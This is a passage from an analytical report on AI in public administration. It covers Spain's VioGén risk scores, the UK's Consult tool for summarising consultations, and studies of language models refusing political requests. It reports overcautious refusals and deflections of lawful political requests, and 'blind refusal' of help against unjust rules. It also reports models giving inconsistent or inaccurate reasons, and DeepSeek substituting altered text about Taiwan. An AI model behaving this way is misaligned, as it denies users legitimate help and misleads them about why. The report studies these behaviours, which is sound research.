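The police can still only raise a score. The protocol formally makes the officer responsible for the final assessment, whether or not they agree with the software. Its scoring rules do not require the officer to explain why a low score should stand, although Eticas had recommended written reasons in every case. After the first assessment, the police notify judges and prosecutors of a routine review only if the risk level has gone up, so a court may hear nothing about a woman who stays at low risk.

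Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that VioGén's recommendations often become "concealed decisions". An officer who sees "low risk" first tends to interpret the woman's account in that light, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A single category also looks more precise than the messy facts behind it, and a busy officer has little time to question it. Above all, each level is already tied to a set of police measures, so accepting the score largely determines the police response.

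The last point is the most convincing, because the protocol itself makes the connection. Her evidence on officers' behaviour is thinner, since it relies on the 95% figure from 2014. She also writes that 55 of 247 murdered women had negligible or low scores, although the newspaper had scores for only 98 of them. Sanz Gallardo sees VioGén 2 as an attempt to give officers more room for judgement. The extra information may help, but officers have gained no new power over the score.

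### Who answers for missing protection

Responsibility in these cases can shift among the officer, the designers and the ministry. The officer formally adopts the assessment but did not design the formula. The designers can reply that they provide only an estimate. The ministry's manual, *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes an assessment as a probabilistic aid to professionals, not a prediction of the future. The ministry chose the form and the measures but depends on the information officers enter.

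Judges can act as a check on VioGén by ordering protection whatever the score, but they sometimes rely on the score instead. In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón reported her husband's threats and asked a court to stop him from seeing their two daughters. According to AlgorithmWatch, the judge refused, partly because VioGén had returned a low score, and her husband killed both girls seven months later. A judge in Málaga told the BBC that she treats the score as one element among several and sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low scores. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, notes that nobody has systematically studied how the scores influence courts or the police.

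Spanish law lets victims and their families claim compensation from the state without settling who was at fault. In 2016 a man killed his wife near Seville, a month after she had asked for protection. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020) reports that officers had concluded she faced little risk. In 2020 the National Court found that the Guardia Civil had given her "inadequate" protection and ordered the Interior Ministry to pay her family €180,000, with €20,000 going to each parent and €70,000 to each of her two children.

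The details match the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whom VioGén had placed at negligible risk. A judge had refused her a restraining order, citing that score and her husband's clean record. Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* describes the ruling as compensation for a "calculation error", but the ministry had to pay for what its police had failed to do.

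The state can also be liable for the courts' role. In *Sentencia nº 1263/2018* (2018), Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, awarded €600,000 to a woman whose former partner had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit that a court had allowed. The decision was not based on VioGén.

Such claims remain difficult, because the man commits the violence and the family has to show that the state's inaction caused the harm. Molina Sánchez suggests treating the harm as a lost opportunity. If proper protection would have had a 40% chance of preventing a death, for example, the family would receive 40% of full compensation and would not have to prove that the woman would have lived. Molina Sánchez proposes estimating these chances from statistics on VioGén's own performance.

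This would make a low score easier to challenge in court, though only after someone has been hurt. It would also require figures on how women at similar risk fare with and without protection. The debate about the 98 deaths lacks those figures, and the ministry has seldom let outside researchers use the data that might supply them.

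## AI summaries of public consultations and what reaches officials

Before a government changes a law, it often holds a public consultation, in which anyone may send written answers to a set of questions. The British government runs about 600 a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Ministers can't read them all, so they rely on summaries, which always include only some of what people wrote. Someone whose objection is left out probably won't notice, since nobody promised her an individual reply, whereas a woman with a low VioGén score may at least notice how little the police do for her.

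Consult is an AI tool for sorting responses to public consultations. Incubator for AI, a UK government team, built it as part of Humphrey, a set of civil service tools. Its first live consultation concerned Scottish proposals to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox injections. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded between December 2024 and February 2025. The UK government said in a press release that the results would inform a bill announced that May.

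### Where an objection can disappear

Suppose 20 of 2,000 respondents live on islands, where a nurse visits once a month to give them Botox injections for severe sweating in a hired hall. They object that a rule requiring licensed premises would end her visits. The bill's drafters could easily make an exception for her if they knew about the objection.

DSIT's official transparency record, *Consult*, and the first live evaluation, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), describe the steps that turn responses into counts. Any of these steps could drop the islanders' objection.

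| Step | What happens | How the objection could vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Topic generation | Consult processes all the answers to a question and lists topics | Visiting nurses never become a topic |
| Consolidation | Consult groups similar topics | The objection becomes part of "cost of premises" |
| Refinement | Consult rewords topics that take a side into neutral ones | The topic becomes "premises rules", which supporters of strict rules share |
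| Sign-off | Officials merge, split, add or edit themes | They cut the theme because it looks minor |
| Mapping | A language model assigns each response to themes | The islanders' responses go under "safety" only, or under no theme |

Policy staff then see how often each theme came up, and in the current version they can also open the original responses. An official who looks only at the counts would miss the islanders' responses, which can still be found by reading everything under "cost of premises". Whoever edits the list of themes therefore has a little of the power the gatekeeper had in the council example, perhaps without knowing which objections the edits affect.

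### What the Scottish evaluation measured

Four Scottish officials worked on the list of themes, and six then checked how Consult had assigned the responses. Each checker saw a response with Consult's themes already ticked and could add or remove ticks. Makinson and colleagues treated the corrected version as the right answer and calculated an F1 score for each response, the measure Majithia and colleagues used for chatbot answers. If Consult ticked themes A and B and the checker added C, the score was 0.8.

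The average was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing on 60% of responses. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult tended to assign too few.

Reviewers could also tick "Other" if a response gave a reason that no theme covered. They did this 793 times, while Consult had used the label 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no reason where a reviewer thought there was one.

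Some reviewers used "Other" for generally negative answers, and some had forgotten that a suitable theme existed. But when they went back over the responses marked "Other", they often found that a theme missing from the shorter list officials used had been in Consult's original long list. Officials had taken part in several rounds of editing before the mapping began. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the first list more and changed it less. Consult had apparently identified many of these views, which the institution then lost when it condensed the list.

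### How a high average can hide a lost objection

The "Other" count is a rough measure of omitted views, but Makinson and colleagues did not report which views these were or whether they belonged to a minority. The headline score is of little help here. Suppose that Consult averages 0.80 on the 1,980 responses that do not come from islanders. If it gets all 20 islanders right as well, the overall average is

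$$\frac{1980 \times 0.80 + 20 \times 1}{2000} = 0.802$$

If Consult gets all 20 responses completely wrong, the average is 0.792. If each islander also mentioned safety and Consult caught that, the average is 0.799, even though Consult missed the objection every time. The evaluators leave a response out of the average when neither Consult nor the reviewer assigns it a theme, because its score is undefined.

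A more useful figure would be the share of each theme's responses that Consult found. The Scottish evaluation does not give this, but one can work it out for the question whose counts and corrections it lists in full. These are five of the ten themes:

| Theme | Responses according to reviewers | Of these, found by Consult | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 234 | 94% |
| B | 329 | 259 | 79% |
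| I | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| H | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| J | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Consult missed half of the responses on theme J, the rarest theme. With numbers this small, that could be chance, and Consult did well on theme H, which was almost as rare. But the evaluation's other main test could not have detected the problem, because it compared the order of themes by frequency, and J came last in both lists.

Makinson and colleagues defend this test by arguing that policymakers usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. That makes sense for judging the general mood, but people who answer consultations choose to take part, so their numbers are a poor guide to public opinion. Much of the value of a consultation lies in learning something the government had not thought of, which one good letter can supply. American law partly reflects this, since courts can strike down a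 regulation if the agency failed to respond to a significant comment, however few people made it.

### A larger trial on disability benefits

Consult has since processed evidence for the Independent Water Commission, and the Department for Work and Pensions tried it on a consultation about health and disability benefits. Incubator for AI's evaluation of the benefits trial, *Consult Evaluation* (2025), is much larger than the Scottish one, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to 17 questions. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and the average score was 0.816. Two people reviewing the same response agreed exactly 65% of the time and scored 0.710 against each other. Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

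This comparison favours Consult, because both people started from its ticks. If one reviewer corrected a quarter of the responses and the other corrected a different quarter, each would agree with Consult on 75% of responses but with each other on only 50%. Consult would score higher even if every correction were justified. Reviewers may also have accepted doubtful ticks, since they typically spent 19 seconds on a response. A fairer test would have people assign themes before seeing Consult's, much as Agudo proposed for Spanish police officers.

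Rare views got even less attention than in Scotland. The evaluators left any theme that covered fewer than 5% of responses out of the ranking test, because small changes in frequency could cause large jumps in rank. This threshold would have excluded the islanders, at 1%. Consult also could not mark a response as outside the list of themes. Reviewers could, and they chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses. Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, but 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in the main phase is about 3,200, and the evaluators do not report what these contained.

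The evaluators checked whether Consult treated disabled respondents differently, and found almost identical results for people with and without a disability. This is a valuable check for a consultation on disability benefits, but Consult could still miss a disabled person's unusual objection while its average results for disabled people remained good.

### Studies that measured minority views

Several research teams have tested whether language models leave out minority opinions. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Language models then summarised all 1,000 answers to each question, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each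 person on a scale from 0 to 1.

Summaries from every model scored lower for people who considered themselves in a minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Answers that software identified as having unusual content also scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest. The gap for people picked at random was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. It is a modest difference, though, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48).

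The two definitions of a minority picked out groups that overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had given ordinary answers, and people who gave unusual answers often did not realise it. An agency that wants to protect minority views therefore has to decide which definition to use.

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, studied the official summaries of Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. He used software to compare the meaning of each submission with the sentences in the summaries, and counted 16.9% of participants on one topic and 15.3% on the other as effectively excluded. In the group of submissions that distrusted oversight of AI, the share was 88%.

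The exclusion figures depend on where Mahajan set the cut-off. On the education topic, they ranged from 1.6% to 31.8%, although the same groups always did worst. A low score also doesn't mean that the summary never mentioned a view. The summary on trust, for example, had a sentence about strong scepticism. Mahajan also found that the education summary contained only 13% of the key phrases in the submissions, which he considered inconsistent with good-faith compression. But no six-sentence summary could include most of the 2,272 key phrases.

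In the first version, Mahajan found that the official summaries covered people's views less well than a random selection of participants would. In a later version, he reports that the summaries did better than random text of the same length, though the statistical significance depended on the software used. Low coverage was still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight. Selecting different sentences from the submissions improved coverage of the worst-covered ones without making the summaries longer, so length alone does not explain why critics fared badly.

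A summary may also lose detail from a comment because of who wrote it. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 182 comments on American environmental rules, changing only the name and occupation of the supposed author. Eight models produced over 106,000 summaries, which kept less of the original meaning when the comment was attributed to a street vendor than to a financial analyst. Gender made no difference, and the effects of race were inconsistent. An agency could avoid much of this by removing occupations before summarising, but sometimes an occupation is part of the argument, as it would be for the visiting nurse.

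Choosing a different model can also change the list of themes. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on which foods American shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. Each model correctly identified whether a comment supported the rule in 93% to 96% of cases, yet the average number of themes ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another. When the researchers supplied a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that the list suppressed the differences without resolving them. Consult's sign-off step could have the same effect, and once everyone works from the same list, high agreement does not show that the list was adequate.

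### What human analysts would have missed

Human teams also sample, merge and omit. They usually draw up their themes from a subset of responses, because doing so for all of them is too much work. If a team reads a random 200 of the 2,000 Scottish responses, the chance that it sees none of the 20 islanders is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{200}{2000}\right)^{20} \approx 12\%$$

With a sample of 100, it is about 36%. Even if one islander is in the sample, an analyst may not think a single response deserves a theme. Consult uses every response available when it generates themes, and the Scottish reviewers thought this made them less likely to find only what they expected.

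People also assign themes inconsistently. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. Most of the studies of minority views lack a comparable human baseline, so they show that AI summaries under-represent some people but not that officials would do better.

At the Scottish reviewers' typical pace of 23 seconds per answer, just checking 100,000 answers to one question would take about 640 hours. Without a tool, a department might hire contractors, delay the policy or skim the answers. The Scottish reviewers said that Consult left them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy.

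The advantage depends partly on what officials do with the time they save. According to the UK government's press release, officials will always review the themes and how responses are sorted. In the Scottish trial they checked the responses one by one, but told the evaluators they would rather not in future. If they check only a sample, they could take extra care over responses with no theme or with "No Reason Given", because the Scottish errors suggest that missing arguments are likely to be there.

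People can also reach officials outside consultations. The Scottish Government met and corresponded with people in the field as well, so the nurse's professional body might have raised the islanders' objection. People without such an organisation depend more on the summary.

### A record that respondents could check

An islander can compare the final analysis with what she wrote, and the Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024) page includes responses published with respondents' permission. But if the analysis doesn't mention visiting nurses, she can't tell whether officials considered her point and rejected it or never saw it. To find out, she would need to know which themes Consult assigned to her response, whether a reviewer changed them, and what happened to any earlier theme that fitted better. To trace an earlier theme, she would need the long list,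 with a note of whether officials kept, merged or cut each theme and why.

Much of this information already exists. Consult stores the themes for each response, and each round of editing in Scotland produced new versions of the theme documents. A department could give every respondent, including those who do not want their response published, a private reference number to look up their own entry.

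*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that researchers at Utrecht University built for a European Union consultation on digital fairness. The dashboard covers 4,322 submissions and ties every topic to a word-for-word quotation. A visitor can open a submission and see what the AI model extracted from it. The system also records passages it skipped as too garbled or too short to be useful, so a respondent could discover that the model never processed part of her text. About 11% of the extracted items, including complaints about payment companies censoring content, fell outside the categories the researchers had set in advance, so a fixed list would have missed them.

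Such a record still would not show that an official read the quotation or gave it any weight. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* therefore calls for more than traceability, including a way for the people represented to contest a summary and a clear connection between what a government hears and what it decides. If the Scottish Government published the draft themes for two weeks before settling the bill, the islanders could point out that "premises rules" does not cover their nurse while the drafters could still make an exception for her.

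## Refusals of political requests in Chinese and American models

The Scottish officials who used Consult could see and edit the list of themes that determined which objections reached them, but someone who asks a general-purpose language model for help with a political task has no such list. The developer chose in advance what the model should decline, perhaps under pressure from a government, and users usually learn of a restriction only when the model refuses their request. Researchers have tried to identify these restrictions by sending models thousands of political requests and classifying the replies.

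### How a Chinese rule becomes a guardrail

China regulates chatbots much as it regulates social media. The state sets broad prohibitions and companies enforce them. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), supervises the companies and can fine them or shut them down. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before its public release. In 2024, 238 services did so.

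Developers have to turn a vague phrase like "harming the nation's image" into something a computer can apply. They can do this by training the model, adding a filter, or leaving sources out of the training data. During a CAC campaign in 2025, BaiChuan stopped using data sources that the regulator considered questionable, and other companies improved their software for recognising politically sensitive text. Some filters do more than block a reply. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes suggests a change of topic and then erases the conversation.

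A developer risks more when its model answers a forbidden question than when it declines a harmless one, because the regulator may punish the company for the first, while the second only annoys a user. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, therefore expected guardrails to cover more than the state itself would censor. Pan and Xu found a possible example when they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. It refused, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong stand nearby.

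### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu collected 145 questions about Chinese politics to test whether Chinese models withhold more than others. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. In 2023 and 2025, they put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, in up to 100 separate conversations each.

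When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

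Chinese models may refuse because the companies censor them, or because decades of internet censorship have left their training data without the facts. To separate these explanations, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, where gaps in Chinese-language text should matter less. Models refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 less sensitive questions, so inability or general reluctance doesn't fully explain their refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. That may be because of the rules, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the result.

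The 30 less sensitive questions are weaker evidence against the training-data explanation than they seem, because the gaps in censored data would also be on the sensitive topics. Pan and Xu also count short replies containing "I do not know" as refusals, and a model that lacked the information might reply that way. But language models often invent facts they lack, so refusal rates of 36% and 60% look more like the result of deliberate training or filtering than of ignorance. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

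### The same request in three places

Liu and colleagues dealt with much of this uncertainty by changing only where a request was set. In one request, an ordinary citizen asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful protest in the Chinese cities of Zhengzhou and Qingdao about the government's rules on protest zones. Otherwise identical versions place the protest in Lisbon and Porto, or in two supposedly fictional towns. The researchers wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics. The citizen supports the government's policy in half of them and opposes it in the other half. Half also ask for help organising other people, and the rest ask for help with something the citizen can do alone, such as writing an opinion piece.

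They sent these to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), four American ones (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google), and two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
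| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Only the place names and the name of the government had changed, so a general reluctance to discuss politics cannot explain the difference.

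The Chinese models also often refused to help citizens organise in favour of the government. When the citizen supported the policy, the models refused 24% of requests to act alone and 54% of requests to organise others. When the citizen opposed it, the rates were 42% and 66%. Organising a harmless community event, such as a book drive for a library, raised refusals by only about 8 percentage points, though there were just 12 such requests.

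This resembles how Chinese censors treat social media. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together. Rulers can learn from criticism which policies are failing, but a crowd can threaten them whatever its slogan. The models are less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests to voice opposition alone, though they seem able to tell the difference. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests rather than fulfil them, three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as not involving mobilisation 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, usually declined even to classify requests about organising in China.

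The broader claim that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics in general has weaker support. Liu and colleagues also compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with harmful requests on other subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests. But when the researchers split the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, about a quarter of the splits produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. Pan and Xu found a much clearer contrast, but all their questions were about China.

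### Why counting refusals misses deflection

Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. When a request involved organising others, refusals still rose by nearly 30 percentage points, about as much as in English. But the gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to 18. Someone who counted only refusals might conclude that the models treat Chinese politics more openly when people write in Chinese.

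This is partly because the models changed how they withheld help. Evasive or heavily qualified replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting these as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points. These replies therefore account for about a third of the apparent increase in openness. The rest may be real, although the classification of the Chinese replies was still preliminary.

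The 23% covers replies that gave part of what the user wanted, so it is not quite a strict count of deflections, and some users will have got something useful. Liu and colleagues classed a reply as a refusal if it only pointed to official channels and gave no help.

Deflection is easy to miss because the quickest way to find refusals is to search for typical phrases. Pan and Xu, for example, counted replies of under 100 characters that contained words such as "sorry" or "I cannot". A long, courteous paragraph about the lawful expression of opinions would pass as an answer. Catching it requires comparing each reply with the request, which is harder to do consistently. Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers, which agreed on 97% of replies when they only had to identify refusals, but on 86.5% when they also had to separate full help from partial help.

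A deflection can be worse for the user than a refusal, because she may not realise that she should look elsewhere. In an extreme case, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat an encyclopaedia passage about Taiwan, and it returned a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

### American models and other countries' rulers

American models almost never refused Liu and colleagues' requests about other countries, but refused 23% of those about China. Nearly all of these refusals concerned organising. The American models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise opposition in China and just under a quarter of requests to organise support, based on calculations from the published estimates.

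The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether this happens with other restrictive governments. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta does not control, and one of Meta's models was in the test.

The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026 they asked ten models, from five American companies and DeepSeek, for a critical protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. They sent every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. They switched off the cloud hosts' extra safety filters so the results would reflect the models themselves.

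On average the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board gives separate rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
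| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

A model's country of origin mattered much less in the Board's results than in Pan and Xu's study, since DeepSeek's models behaved much like Google's and Meta's. Google's two models also differed completely from each other, so a single company policy can hardly explain the results. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were about nine times as high for restrictive places, but because the sample has only ten places, the data are compatible with anything from roughly three to 27 times.

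The difference appeared only in requests for critical material. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused more than 90% of requests for material that justified or satirised violence, again with no significant difference between the two groups.

The reasons the models gave for refusing included danger to the people involved, political neutrality and the risk of inflaming tensions. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the king. Llama often gave no reason.

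In other replies, models cited rules that they did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia, sometimes saying that it could not criticise any specific political leader. Yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The Board warns that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused. A user who receives only one of these replies cannot see the inconsistency, and may believe that the company applies the rule to every leader.

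National law does not fully explain the refusals either. Llama produced every requested flyer against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey and four of five against the Saudi crown prince, although both countries punish such criticism. Taiwan allows it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of requests about the other permissive places. The models may be responding to how dangerous or contested a subject seems in their training data rather than to the law.

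The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study and got no immediate reply (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

### Unannounced changes

About every two weeks, Dai and colleagues' monitoring tool, AI Watchman, prompts models to repeat roughly 3,100 Wikipedia pages word for word. Refusals are easier to detect in this task than in an open-ended conversation. DeepSeek refused to repeat about 31% of the pages on subjects that China censors heavily, and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

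Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of pages about Israel's global image to refusing 60%. GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September GPT-5, which had previously refused no pages about abortion, began refusing 20% of them, and GPT-4.1's refusals of abortion pages rose soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change on abortion. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill that let private citizens sue people who distribute abortion medication.

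These percentages are based on only about ten pages per topic in AI Watchman, so the rise for Israel probably means six refused pages instead of two, and the rise for abortion on GPT-5 came from two pages. Because models also vary from one attempt to the next, Dai and colleagues ran some of the abortion pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model openly refused the main article on abortion 88 times and an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although the second article had passed in the regular run. A control page about skilled workers passed every time. The researchers conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they can only speculate about the reason, and the Texas bill may be a coincidence.

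GPT-4.1's explanations do little to clarify why it refused. In about 70% of its refusals, it cited the length of the text. It gave length as one reason for declining a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

OpenAI's separate safety filter had its highest blocking rate, 5.2%, on the pages about sensitive Chinese subjects, most often because it detected violence. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting to suppress accounts of Chinese history. It is more like the case of the invented housing file, which a filter blocked because the file mentioned threats.

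Outsiders could keep up this kind of monitoring, but Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs on DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost $11,000 to $14,000 a year in fees, and many times more with enough repetitions to measure random variation.

### From a refused prompt to an institution's decision

All four studies found patterns in what models decline, but none observed an office to see whether a refusal changed a decision. The researchers wrote the requests themselves and mostly sent them through developers' interfaces, without the conversation in which a real user might rephrase or complain.

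Suppose an immigration officer uses a tool built on one of these models to summarise conditions in China for an asylum claim. If the tool refuses, she may find a human rights report within minutes, and the claimant loses nothing. If it returns a mild summary that leaves out the persecution of the claimant's group, she may reject the claim without knowing that anything is missing. Pan and Xu's results make such a rejection conceivable, but they do not show that one has happened. Showing that would require comparing decisions in offices that use different models, or giving officers the same files with different summaries.

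The refusals are nondecisions in Bachrach and Baratz's sense only if a demand fails to reach someone who could act on it. An activist can still write a flyer herself if a model refuses to write it. Pan and Xu suggest that users who already know the subject lose little from a refusal, while those who turn to a model for basic facts lose more. If so, the effect would be largest among people who do not know what they could have demanded.

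### Local caution or exported restrictions

People who accept that these patterns exist still disagree about what they mean. One view is that the models are cautious for good reasons. A company has to obey the law where it operates, and Dai and colleagues accept that many of DeepSeek's refusals can be understood as compliance with Chinese law. A flyer against the king could also put someone in a Thai prison, and the model may not know whether the user is in Thailand. Some evidence fits this view. When models in the Board's study advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of the explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Concern for participants' safety could also explain why the American models were more reluctant to help organise opposition than support in China.

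The Oversight Board argues that these refusals export repression. Someone in Brisbane who wants to protest about events in Saudi Arabia breaks no Australian law, but a model may give her less help with a flyer than it would give someone protesting about Chile. Concern for her safety would justify a warning, and she could then decide for herself whether to use the flyer.

Liu and colleagues point out that a filter on a company's own servers affects only people who use those servers, while a tendency trained into a model remains in every copy. Their experiment cannot separate the two. The Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud, mostly in the United States and with the cloud's filters off, and the models still refused about a third of requests about restrictive places, so at least some of the restriction is probably in the models themselves. A company that builds a product on such a model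 could pass the restriction on to its customers without knowing about it.

Nobody has identified a government demand that would explain the American models' refusals. The training data might be enough to explain them. Tang describes a separate study in *Nature*, which found that text influenced by governments can affect American models. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The study found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. A restriction could thus reach users abroad even if no official requested it and no company agreed to it. Caution may explain why a model declines, but the user in Brisbane still gets no answer.

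Governments can also influence a model without passing a law like China's. In its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025), the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups, lists informal pressure, investment and procurement alongside formal and softer rules. The United States used procurement in July 2025, when the Trump administration announced that federal agencies would buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".

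The Global Network Initiative recommends that governments limit only illegal outputs, and warns that restricting what goes into a model is likely to have disproportionate effects. This does not settle the disagreement, because a flyer can be illegal in Thailand and legal in Australia. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a discussion among the Initiative's members and outside experts that covered the difficulties companies face when governments demand limits on AI content.

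Social media companies partly address this problem by sometimes blocking a post only in the country that prohibits it, and some publish figures on government requests. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to such requests and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction has affected a reply, and to name the country. This would resemble many public authorities' duty to give reasons, but companies would adopt it voluntarily.

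These measures suit a filter that a company added at a government's request. They are much harder to apply to a tendency that a model learned from its data, because the company may not know the tendency exists and has no request to disclose. The Board found such tendencies with two simple prompts about ten places, and a developer could run the same test on each new model before release and publish the results.

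## Refusals that ignore whether a rule is just, or give no reason

Unlike the user in Brisbane with her protest flyer, some people ask a model to help them break a rule. Refusing seems easier to justify in these cases, unless the rule itself is indefensible. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models consider whether a rule is defensible. They define blind refusal as declining to help someone get around a rule without regard to whether the rule deserves to be followed.

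### Building unjust rules

The researchers drew on political philosophy for four kinds of reasons that might justify breaking a rule, and included sound rules as a control.

| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The authority has no right to make the rule | A flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photographs that the airline allows |
| The rule is unjust or absurd | All homeowners pay the same for a pool that only the richer ones can use |
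| Officials apply it unfairly | A freelancer owes tax under a rule passed after she earned the money |
| This case deserves an exception | A driver speeds to hospital with a child who is having an allergic reaction |
| Nothing (control) | A fire code limits how many people may be in a building |

They combined these with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and had a Google model write 1,290 short requests in the voice of ordinary users. About 210 were controls. Automated checks removed any case that a moderate, impartial person would not immediately see as unjust, as well as requests for forgery, which a model has a separate reason to decline.

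Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified the replies without being told which model wrote each one. The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases with a defective rule and 4.2% of the controls, so they can tell the two apart to some extent. They still withheld help in 75.4% of the defective cases, including those where they deflected, for example with a sympathetic reply that suggested a lawyer.

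Some of this caution is easy to understand. In more than half of the cases, a helpful answer would have included knowledge that is dangerous elsewhere, such as how to defeat an alarm. But in the remaining cases with a defective rule, the models still withheld help 59.6% of the time. The differences between models were large:

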